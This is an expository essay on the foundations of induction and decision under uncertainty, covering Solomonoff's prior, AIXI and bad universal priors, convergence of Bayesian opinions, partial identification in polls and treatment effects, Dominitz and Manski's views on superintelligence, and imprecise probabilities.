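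The theorem also covers worlds that involve chance. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains, Solomonoff showed that the complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared difference between his predictions and the true probabilities. For a record written in two symbols, the expected total is at most (K ln 2)/2, where K is that complexity in bits. If the true distribution of storms has a 50-bit program, this is about 17, so the predicted chance of a storm will be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 1,700 weeks on average. That many weeks is a long time for a farmer, though the true number could be much smaller. The theorem does not determine when the errors will occur.

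### From prediction to action

Hutter's idealized agent, AIXI, uses a version of this prior to act. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It gives every computable environment a weight of 2^(−K) and adjusts the weights as observations arrive. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, discounting later rewards. AIXI thus has a probability for everything it considers possible, and its computation is unlimited.

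Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same weights to define intelligence, which they describe in words as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward, scaled to between 0 and 1, that an agent with policy π obtains in environment ν, its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν), with the sum running over all computable environments ν.

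An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, and Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction if it and the measure use the same universal machine.

### The choice of machine

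The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The first is shorter in Python. The second could be shorter in a language that had its pattern as a basic command, and an agent using that language might then expect a one after ten zeros.

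If a translator of c bits lets either of two machines run the other's programs, the shortest program for a hypothesis can differ in length between the machines by at most c bits, and the hypothesis's weight by a factor of at most 2^c. The odds between two hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to 2^(2c), because switching machines may lengthen one hypothesis's shortest program by c bits and shorten the other's by c bits.

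For example, suppose one hypothesis is that storms come in 20% of weeks and another is that they come in 60%. With c = 10, the program for the 20% hypothesis might take 20 bits on one machine and 30 on the other, while the program for the 60% hypothesis takes 30 bits on the first and 20 on the second. An agent using the first machine starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the 20% hypothesis, while an agent using the second starts with the same odds against it. Their odds differ by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

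Evidence can overcome this difference. A dry week is twice as likely under the 20% hypothesis (0.8 against 0.4), so it gives one bit of evidence for that hypothesis. A storm is three times as likely under the 60% hypothesis, so it gives about 1.58 bits against the 20% hypothesis. If 20% is the true rate, an average week therefore adds 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.58 = 0.48 bits of evidence for it. After about 41 weeks the agents have seen 20 bits of evidence. The agent that began as a sceptic now has odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the true rate, and the other has odds of about a billion to one. Their odds still differ by the same factor, but both agents are more than 99.9% sure, so few of their decisions will differ.

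A translator could easily take 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The odds could then differ by a factor of 2²⁰⁰⁰, and the farmer would need about 80 years of weekly records to provide 2,000 bits of evidence. A superintelligence with access to the world's scientific data would have vastly more evidence than that on many questions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest placing all relevant prior knowledge at the start of the record, which makes the record so long that the choice of machine hardly affects most predictions. This is a strong reply for ordinary forecasting. The error theorem also supports it, since changing the machine adds at most c bits to K and so at most c to the number of times a deterministic record can surprise the agent.

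The reply does not cover hypotheses that agree about everything seen so far. No record of dry weeks distinguishes "dry forever" from "dry until next week, then storms", so the odds between them remain the prior odds. Two fixed machines will make increasingly similar predictions on most long records. But Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the record first, even a record of everything humanity knows, and then choose the machines, the probabilities they assign to it can differ by any factor. The limit on the number of errors also helps little where a single error would be disastrous.

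We could avoid the problem if one universal machine were the natural choice. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find it by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that these weights never settle into a stable pattern. We could instead require a short translator to some familiar machine, but we would still have to choose the familiar machine.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

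No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, because that would require finding every program that produces a given string, and no general method can determine which of the programs still running will eventually produce it. We can approximate the prior by stopping the search after a fixed time, but the approximation is no longer guaranteed to succeed on every computable sequence.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that this loss is unavoidable. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to reduce inductive reasoning to formal rules. Given any computable method that assigns a probability to the next symbol in a binary sequence, we can build a sequence in which each symbol is 1 if the method gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. This sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

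The result can be surprisingly simple. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of symbols so far + 2). Putnam's construction then gives:

| Symbols so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

A child would soon spot the alternation that defeats Laplace's rule. A programmer could add alternating sequences to the rule's hypotheses, but the improved rule would fail on another sequence, and so would every later improvement. Greater intelligence can therefore move the failure to more obscure sequences but not eliminate it. For an advanced predictor, this may rarely matter in nature, because generating such a sequence requires running the predictor itself, but it is a more realistic concern when another agent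 has a copy of the predictor.

Putnam also wanted a system of inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this requirement makes the problem harder. Scientific hypotheses need at least the language of arithmetic. In one well-known framework, every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every falsehood 0, so defining the probabilities within arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth there, which a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski shows is impossible. The paper finds a weaker framework, based on what one can prove rather than what is true, in which the probabilities can be defined within arithmetic, though no program can compute them.

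### How a bad machine can ruin AIXI

For a predictor, a poor choice of machine adds a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no similar guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a prior can stop it from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it.

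Leike and Hutter's most striking example is the "dogmatic prior", a universal prior that gives a very high weight to an environment called hell. Hell can be defined for any computable policy, however foolish. It behaves exactly like a normal environment as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. So if AIXI starts out 99% sure that it is in hell, nothing it observes while following the policy can lower that probability. Deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01, because the agent gets nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

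Suppose AIXI earns a reward for every symbol it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only one in three right. AIXI sticks to the policy even though tossing a coin would get half of them right. Only an agent that cares solely about the next reward is immune to this, because no threat about the future can deter it.

The machine behind this prior is fairly similar to an ordinary one. If the prior assigns hell a probability of 99%, the machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and the level of dogmatism, which can be short if the policy is "do nothing". A difference in program length that would hardly matter for prediction can therefore ruin the agent's behaviour.

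Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, every possible scrambling of the agent's actions is equally likely, so all actions look equally good and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents a version of AIXI with limited computation from acting.

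These results carry over to Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as any agent can, even when the measure uses an ordinary machine. If the machine is chosen suitably, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Dominance doesn't help either, although Wald's theorem made it look like a reasonable minimum standard. For any two policies, some computable environment rewards only the first, so no policy dominates another if the agent must allow for every computable environment.

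A designer would not choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their examples unnatural. But more computing power would not fix a bad prior, since AIXI has unlimited computation and still cannot escape one. Extra exploration can help, and one modified agent approaches the best possible performance, averaged over time, in every computable environment. To do so, it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard after falling into a trap, because the standard then compares it only with the best it could do inside the trap. The problem disappears in some simpler worlds where the agent can always return to any earlier situation and cares enough about the distant future, but in the real world some mistakes are permanent.

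### Are simpler worlds more probable?

Solomonoff's prior is often presented as a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to Legg and Hutter's use of it. People disagree widely about what counts as simple, and superintelligent machines might too. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, whatever definition of simplicity is used. Scientists find both simplicity and complexity in nature, as when elementary particles combine into molecules and galaxies. Dominitz and Manski also question why a scientist should pick one hypothesis at all, instead of reporting what follows from every plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence.

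A counting argument gives Occam's razor some support. At most 1,000 rival hypotheses can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, so an agent considering infinitely many must give all the others a lower probability. If each hypothesis is a program, very long programs must on the whole be improbable, because there are only finitely many programs of any given length. But the argument still allows an agent to give most of its probability to programs of exactly a million bits, and it does not favour a 20-bit program over a 30-bit one. The past success of simple theories in physics is better evidence for the razor, but an agent must already have a prior to extend that pattern to new cases.

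Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a different preference for simplicity. Suppose a program must learn to sort pictures into those with a cat and those without. It starts with a class of possible rules and picks the one that makes fewest errors on a sample. If the class is too flexible, some rule will fit the sample by luck and then fail on new pictures. Statisticians measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can sort in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide three points, unless these lie in a row, into any two groups, but cannot do the same for any four. If a class has VC dimension d and the sample has m examples, the gap between a rule's error rate on the sample and its true error rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

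√((d + log(1/δ))/m), multiplied by a constant.

A lower d gives a stronger guarantee, so someone who wants one has a reason to use a simple class, whether or not the world is simple. However, the guarantee assumes that all the examples come independently from the same source. Even then, the chosen rule is guaranteed only to be close to the best in its class, and every rule in the class may be bad.

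This notion of simplicity applies to classes of hypotheses, not individual ones, and differs from program length. Sine curves have only one adjustable number, but the class has infinite VC dimension because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels on any number of suitably placed points. A small class of very complicated rules has as good a guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

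In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to learners that want to keep complex hypotheses available. These learners can divide a large class of hypotheses into a series of smaller ones, and prefer a hypothesis from a richer class only if it fits the data sufficiently better. The theory does not determine how to divide the large class, and different divisions can favour different hypotheses.

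The disagreement with Dominitz and Manski is therefore narrower than it looks. They accept that simplicity can be useful in designing algorithms, and they quote Sterkenburg's statement that the argument does not rely on the assumption that the truth is simple. Without that assumption, the argument cannot justify using 2^(−K) as the probability that a world is real. Sterkenburg adds that Solomonoff's predictor succeeds because it gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight, as many other priors do, rather than because it favors short programs.

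### When opinions converge

Bayesians often reply that initial probabilities matter little because evidence will eventually bring reasonable agents' probabilities close together. Suppose one farmer starts as if she had seen 1 storm in 10 weeks and another as if he had seen 9 in 10, so their initial probabilities of a storm are 0.1 and 0.9. After both see 30 storms in 100 weeks, their probabilities are 31/110 (about 0.28) and 39/110 (about 0.35). After 300 storms in 1,000 weeks, they are about 0.30 and 0.31.

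The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Suppose two agents agree about which events have probability zero, and both update on the same growing record. Then each is certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, even one in the distant future, will shrink towards zero. The theorem applies to rescaled versions of Solomonoff's prior on any two machines, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

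The agents must agree about what is impossible. Suppose a third farmer is certain that storms never come in more than 20% of weeks. This farmer will never give the next storm a probability above 0.2, even after centuries with a rate of 30%. The theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement takes. Two agents can remain far apart for longer than either will exist, or until long after they must make an important decision. And each agent's certainty that they will converge comes from its own prior, which may give probability zero to the world it is actually in. For an agent to converge to the truth, its prior must also give a positive probability to everything that the true distribution does.

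Neth argues that these limits create a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff's prior. Defenders appeal to convergence when critics object that the prior depends on the choice of machine, and to computable approximations when critics object that nobody can compute it. But by Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case they don't meet the condition for convergence.

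Two agents with different priors can disagree more as they see the same evidence. Suppose one treats every symbol as a fair coin toss, while the other gives some probability to an endless string of zeros. If they observe nothing but zeros, the second agent becomes almost certain that the zeros will continue forever. The first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 and an endless run of zeros a probability of zero, so their disagreement about the endless run approaches the maximum possible. Actual approximations to Solomonoff's prior would allow for far more patterns than the coin-tossing agent does, but Neth argues that nothing guarantees they will agree with one another.

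Designers could restore the guarantee by allowing only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. All the permitted agents would then rule out some of the same computable sequences from the start. If the world followed one of those sequences, the agents might agree with one another and still be wrong.

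## Questions that more data of the same kind cannot settle

Evidence can bring agents with different priors to agree only if it bears on the question that divides them, and some kinds of data never do, however much is collected. Econometricians call this an identification problem. Dominitz and Manski focus on such problems in their paper on artificial superintelligence (first written in September 2025 and revised in May 2026), and they doubt that AI is on course to handle them better than people do.

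In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated identification from sampling error by imagining an agent that has observed so much that it knows the exact probability distribution of its observations (quoted at length in Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). Errors due to a small sample then disappear, and whatever the agent still cannot work out is an identification problem. A farmer with only ten weeks of weather records has a small sample. But if bad storms also smash the rain gauge, the records have gaps in exactly the weeks that matter, and another century of records from similar gauges would have the same gaps.

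### Missing answers

Suppose an agent wants to know the average of some outcome that lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of voters who support a candidate. A share r of the population would answer a survey, and the average among these people is m. If the average among everyone else is u, the average for the whole population is

r × m + (1 − r) × u.

A large enough random sample lets the agent estimate the response rate r and the respondents' average answer m as precisely as it likes, but contains no information about u, the average among people who did not answer. Without further assumptions, u could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall average lies between rm and rm + (1 − r). The width of this interval is 1 − r, the share of people whose answers are missing, regardless of the sample size.

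The interval can be very wide in practice. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examine a New York Times/Siena College poll from summer 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 American voters and 1,532 responded, a rate of about 1.36%. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The lower limit for Trump's support among all voters is therefore 0.0136 × 0.544 = 0.0074, and the upper limit is 0.0074 + 0.9864 = 0.9938.

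If the pollsters assume that non-respondents resemble respondents, which statisticians call data "missing at random", then u equals m and the answer is exactly 0.544. The poll's published margin of error, 2.8 percentage points, covers only sampling error. Calling a hundred times as many voters would reduce it to 0.28 points, but the interval would still run from 0.007 to 0.994. With the same split among respondents, about 92% of voters would have to answer before pollsters could conclude, without any assumption, that Trump was ahead.

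Pollsters know that some groups answer less often than others, so they give more weight to the members of those groups who do answer. This still assumes that respondents resemble non-respondents within each group. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the assumption becomes more plausible as investigators record more characteristics of each person. If so, a superintelligence that knew thousands of facts about every voter would have little reason to doubt the assumption.

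Dominitz and Manski reply that accounting for extra characteristics does not generally make the assumption that data are missing at random better, and can make it worse. Suppose half of all voters support a candidate, half answer polls, and the two are unrelated, so the data are missing at random. A mailing list contains everyone who supports the candidate or answers polls. Among people on the list, half of the respondents support the candidate, but all of the non-respondents do. A pollster who adjusted for being on the list would introduce an error. An agent that understood how the list was compiled would avoid this mistake, but more columns of data would not necessarily give it that understanding.

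### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some answers are missing because people do not give them, and others because the event never happened. For example, when a patient takes a drug, nobody observes what would have happened to that patient without it.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a hypothetical study of 2,000 patients with HIV. Of these, 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not, and 500 people in each group died. We can find the lowest possible death rate had everyone taken AZT by supposing that all 600 untreated patients would have survived on it, and the highest by supposing that all 600 would have died.

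| If everyone had | Lowest possible death rate | Highest possible death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Taken AZT | 500/2,000 = 0.25 | 1,100/2,000 = 0.55 |
| Gone without AZT | 500/2,000 = 0.25 | 1,900/2,000 = 0.95 |

AZT could therefore have lowered the death rate by as much as 0.70 (from 0.95 to 0.25) or raised it by as much as 0.30 (from 0.25 to 0.55). The width of this range is always 1 when there are two treatments and an outcome between 0 and 1, because the missing shares for the two treatments add up to 1. The range also always includes zero, so without assumptions such records can never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

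A randomized trial solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the two groups differ only by chance, and the untreated group shows what would have happened, on average, to the treated group without the drug. The assumption that data are missing at random is then true by design. But real trials lose patients, and some patients don't take their assigned treatment, so the problem returns on a smaller scale.

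Even a perfect trial may not reveal how many patients a drug saves and how many it harms. Suppose 49% of treated patients recover and 21% of untreated ones do. The possibilities range from the drug saving 28% of patients and harming none to it saving 49% and harming 21%, who would have recovered without it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) gives these ranges in an example, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow them. A doctor who considers harming one patient three times as bad as saving one is good should use the drug only if it harms fewer than 14% of patients, so the trial does not settle whether to use it.

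A doctor who cares only about how many patients recover does not have this difficulty, because a 49% recovery rate is better than a 21% rate, whichever patients recover. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) contrasts basing decisions on predicted outcomes with basing them on individual effects, which nobody can observe even after treatment. Whether a superintelligence would need to know these effects therefore depends partly on its values.

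### Assumptions that only narrow the interval

An agent can make assumptions that narrow the range of possible answers without giving an exact number. Methods for doing this are known as partial identification. In the poll, for instance, about a third of voters identify with each party, which might justify assuming that Trump's support among non-respondents is between 30% and 70%. An analyst who suspects that supporters of the trailing candidate answer less often might instead assume that non-respondents favour Trump by up to 10 points less than respondents do.

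| Assumption about non-respondents | Trump's support among all voters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 to 0.994 |
| Between 30% and 70% support him | 0.303 to 0.698 |
| Their support is 0 to 10 points lower than respondents' | 0.445 to 0.544 |
| Their support is the same as respondents' | 0.544 |

Only the last assumption puts Trump ahead for certain. That precision makes the conclusion less credible under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", which states that credibility decreases as assumptions get stronger. The law does not determine how credible any particular assumption is, but it is a reason not to treat 0.544 as the pollsters' finding, since they assumed most of it.

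A weak assumption is sometimes enough to bound a drug's effect. Suppose the patients who chose AZT were sicker, so that with or without the drug they would have been at least as likely to die as the others. Then at least 83% of them would have died without AZT, since 83% of the 600 who went without it died. At most 36% of those 600 would have died with AZT, since 36% of the patients who took it died. The drug then lowers the death rate by between 0.48 and 0.70. But if the patients who chose AZT were healthier or had better doctors, this conclusion has no support.

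Researchers can also use assumptions to combine data from different sources. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records put the chance of survival under some treatment between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients respond alike, the true value must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but leaving it out would not change this result. If two of the ranges had not overlapped, the assumption that the patients respond alike would have been false, so some assumptions of this kind can be tested.

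Critics often complain that the bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gave them up because they were often so conservative. Wide bounds are a good reason to look for defensible assumptions that would narrow them, but a wide interval can still be correct.

### Dominitz and Manski's verdict on AI

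In most of decision theory, the state space is given. Dominitz and Manski regard intelligence as largely the ability to choose a realistic one. They do not count fast computation as intelligence, since a calculator has that too. For the poll, the state space is the set of values that Trump's support might have. An agent that shrinks it to the single value 0.544 without good reason shows what they call incredible certitude, and one that keeps the full interval despite having relevant knowledge is a nihilist.

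By this standard, Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning will outperform people. The published methods they survey mostly fill gaps with artificial values, as when a program reconstructs the parts of a CT scan that a metal implant obscures. These methods usually assume that data are missing at random, and Dominitz and Manski found none that used weaker assumptions to produce a range of possible values. They worry that large datasets will make the problem look solved, and that the field focuses too much on the quantity of data and too little on its quality.

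Part of this argument applies to any reasoner. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies neural networks that can represent every causal system in a very broad class exactly. It proves that for almost all such systems, a network trained to match passive observations perfectly may still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a barometer's readings and the weather could be related in the same way whether low readings caused storms or falling air pressure caused both, but pushing the needle down would bring rain only in the first case. The paper also gives an algorithm that determines whether the data are enough to identify an intervention's effect, and estimates the effect if they are, but the network's designers must first supply a correct diagram of what can affect what from another source.

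That result applies equally to machines and people, so it does not support the claim that machines will do no better. The survey of existing methods supports that claim only weakly, because specialised programs for filling gaps in data are a poor guide to AI agents that carry out long research tasks. Such an agent can derive the bounds above in a few lines and can choose a method other than the usual one. Researchers have also begun to combine the output of AI models with bounds of this kind, as in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026). Credible assumptions come from knowing how voters, patients or storms behave, and a superintelligence would know far more about these than any human expert.

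Dominitz and Manski concede that AI might someday find a better approach to decisions under uncertainty, perhaps "a new paradigm" that no human would think of. They compare themselves to people in the 19th century, who could not have imagined relativity or quantum mechanics. But a better rule for choosing when the answer could lie anywhere between 0.007 and 0.994 would not narrow that range.

### Better data, experiments and theories

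A superintelligence could seek data beyond what it was given. A more persuasive pollster could learn more about non-respondents' preferences. In the Current Population Survey, a major American household survey, more than 40% of answers about income are missing, and tax records could supply many of them. Dominitz and Manski agree that a different type of data can remove the problem. But it does so completely only if the agent observes the missing quantity itself. If the agent instead predicts non-respondents' votes from their purchases, it can check the prediction on respondents, but it must then assume that purchases and votes are related in the same way among non-respondents.

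Experiments can also remove the problem, if the agent can run them. Someone who pushes down a barometer's needle soon learns that this does not cause storms. Combining an experiment with ordinary records can reveal more than either does alone. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) considers a case in which 10% of patients die in a randomized trial, but none die when patients choose for themselves. The trial shows a danger and the records show that patients' choices somehow avoid it, so the deaths must depend on which option a patient gets.

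There is only one climate history, and no experiment can rerun the past century with lower greenhouse gas emissions. Several dozen groups of scientists have built climate models without finding one that is clearly best. According to Manski, the models differ because of gaps in scientific understanding, missing or inaccurate measurements, and the approximations needed to run them on existing computers. A superintelligence could do a great deal to fill the gaps in understanding and reduce the need for approximations. It could recover some old measurements from physical traces, but not others.

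A better causal theory is still an assumption when the agent applies it to an outcome nobody has observed, but it is more than a guess because the agent can test it on other outcomes. For example, an agent with an accurate model of how AZT affects the body could check the model on thousands of patients before using it to predict what would have happened to one of them without the drug. Reasoning can also show how much an alternative theory would have to explain. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if some hidden factor, and not smoking, caused smokers' lung cancer, that factor would have to be at least as strongly associated with smoking as lung cancer was. This made the hidden factor much harder to believe in, though it did not rule it out.

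### A prior over the interval

A Bayesian agent can instead assign probabilities to the values in the interval. One agent might think support among non-respondents is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so expect Trump's overall support to be 0.0074 + 0.5 × 0.9864, or about 0.50. Another might think non-respondents' support is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and so expect overall support of about 0.60. Both have an exact expectation to act on, and under the subjective interpretation of probability, both face only risk.

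More polls with the same response rate would not make the agents agree. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) shows that, for a broad class of problems, an agent with unlimited data ends up with roughly its original prior, restricted to the values the data allow. Every value in that range fits the data equally well. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that a policy chosen by updating a prior in this way still depends on the part of the prior that no data can revise. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins does not guarantee agreement here, because it concerns events that could appear in the agents' shared record, and non-respondents' preferences never do.

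There are partial exceptions. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that in some models a suitable prior lets the data determine a quantity they would otherwise leave open. The prior links the hidden quantity to something the agent observes. If that link is wrong, the agent can become very confident of a wrong answer.

Dominitz and Manski object that analysts often have little credible basis for choosing any prior over the missing data. A Bayesian can reply that Dominitz and Manski's bounds need a similar judgement. An analyst who assumes a gap of at most 10 points treats a gap of 11 as impossible, whereas a prior could treat it as merely unlikely. This is a fair criticism of sharp limits, but the evidence is still missing. The analyst has to defend only the limits, while the Bayesian must also defend how probability is spread between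 them.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent ever learns the answer. An election eventually counts the votes of many people who ignored the pollsters, so an agent with a bad prior about how those people would vote can learn from its mistake. An agent that is wrong about how a patient would have fared under the other treatment never observes that outcome, so it may repeat the mistake with every patient it treats.

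## Whether an ideal reasoner needs exact probabilities

When a poll reaches only 1.4% of voters, two agents with different priors about the remaining voters can each have an exact credence that a candidate is ahead, and more polls of the same kind need not make their credences converge. Some philosophers think that neither agent should have an exact credence. When the evidence does not single out one number, they represent beliefs by a set or range of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities.

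Whether a superintelligence would have vague beliefs, ones without exact probabilities, depends on what causes them. People cannot tell by introspection whether their credence is 0.8 or 0.8001, and they rarely have time to weigh all their evidence. If vague beliefs come only from these limits, more intelligence would make them more precise, but if they come from thin evidence, even a perfect reasoner would have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), defenders and opponents of precision both treat exact credences as an ideal. Defenders think a perfect reasoner would always have them, while opponents think the reasoner would also need ideal evidence, such as the known bias of a coin.

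### Beliefs no more definite than the evidence

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) defends precise probabilities but starts with an example against them. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Nothing seems to favour a probability of 0.54 that the next object will be toothpaste over 0.18 or 0.91. Lack of evidence does not fully explain this, because we also know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet a credence near 0.5 is clearly right in that case. Elga grants that faster computers and "brain upgrades" do not seem to help with the bag.

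Joyce concludes that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them. Suppose a coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. By symmetry, 0.5 looks like a harmless credence in heads. But Joyce points out that an agent with exact credences is also committed to very definite beliefs about repeated tosses. Here are three priors it might have:

| What the agent believes about the coin | Next toss is heads | Next ten tosses are all heads |
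|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| Every bias is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| It has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three priors are symmetric between heads and tails, but their probabilities for ten heads differ by a factor of up to 512. An agent that has never seen the coin tossed has little basis for choosing among them, but it can keep all three if it uses imprecise probabilities.

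A range can also result from exact probabilities. Suppose a bridge falls only if both of its cables fail, and an engineer knows from separate records that each cable fails in 10% of storms. If the cables never fail together, the bridge never falls. If they always fail together, it falls in 10% of storms, and if they fail independently, in 1%. To give an exact figure, the engineer has to assume something about how the failures are related, because the separate records don't show it. A superintelligence might work out the relationship from the design of the bridge, but it would then be using further evidence.

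Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that ranges are arbitrary too. If the evidence about the bag is too vague to support one number, it also seems too vague to support a range from 0.2 to 0.8 over one from 0.2 to 0.80001. A defender of imprecision could say that both ranges are permissible, but a defender of precision could then say the same of several exact credences. Carr suggests that the agent should have an exact credence and be uncertain about which credence it ought to have. If the evidence is indeterminate, then what the agent ought to believe is indeterminate, but the agent can still have an exact credence.

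The widest range, from 0 to 1, avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but an agent that starts with it cannot learn. The agent applies Bayes' rule to each probability in its range separately. Suppose it compares two hypotheses and finds evidence that is 1,024 times as likely under one as under the other. If its prior probabilities for the favored hypothesis range from 0.01 to 0.99, the range narrows to between 0.91 and 0.99999. A range from 0 to 1 does not narrow at all, because every probability in it is the result of updating some prior that is also in it. To learn anything, the agent must exclude the most extreme priors before it has evidence against them, so using a range reduces the need for unsupported choices but does not remove it.

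### Small improvements and best guesses

Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Adding a small bonus to one option can also reveal imprecise beliefs. Suppose an agent has no preference between winning $100 if the next object in the bag is toothpaste and winning $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If it considered toothpaste and heads equally likely, it would prefer the coin bet once that prize rose to $101. If its credence in toothpaste instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the toothpaste bet ranges from $10 to $80. The larger prize raises the expected value of the coin bet only from $50 to $50.50, so the agent still has no preference.

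This answers the objection that an agent reveals an exact credence whenever it has to choose. But the test does not show why the agent cannot compare the bets. Someone choosing between 37 × 43 dollars and 39 × 41 dollars, with no time to multiply, might also stay undecided if one offer rose by a dollar. The amounts are $1,591 and $1,599, so in this case multiplying would settle the choice.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports an exact credence, but that people may have vague ones because the exact one is too hard to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that her argument shows only that vagueness sometimes has this cause. The jellyfish case is a problem for her view because it is hard to say what calculation would produce the exact credence.

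DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies imprecise probabilities to the choices of people who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the far future. These altruists cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, and DiGiovanni argues that intuition does not account for those futures precisely enough to rank strategies. On this view, altruists may lack the best guess that people are usually advised to act on in such cases, and should suspend judgement about which strategy is better.

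Vague estimates are sometimes enough for a comparison. We know that an elephant outweighs a dog without weighing either. One strategy may be worth between −50 and 100 and another between −49 and 101, but the second is still clearly better if it is worth exactly 1 more under every probability in the set. DiGiovanni's conclusion requires that one strategy be better than the other under some of the altruist's probabilities and worse under others. That is plausible for effects over millions of years, but less so for decisions whose consequences people understand well.

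### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga argues that imprecise credences fail as a guide to action. Imagine an agent that cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows that it will be offered two bets on tomorrow's weather, one immediately after the other, and that it will learn nothing about the weather in between. If p is the probability of rain, the bets are:

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected gain |
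|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | 15 − 25p |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | 25p − 10 |

Together the bets guarantee a gain of $5. Bet A is favourable if p is below 0.6, and Bet B if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so an agent with an exact credence accepts at least one bet. But if the agent's credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, Bet A has an expected gain between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Neither is clearly better than not betting, so the agent may refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a certain $5.

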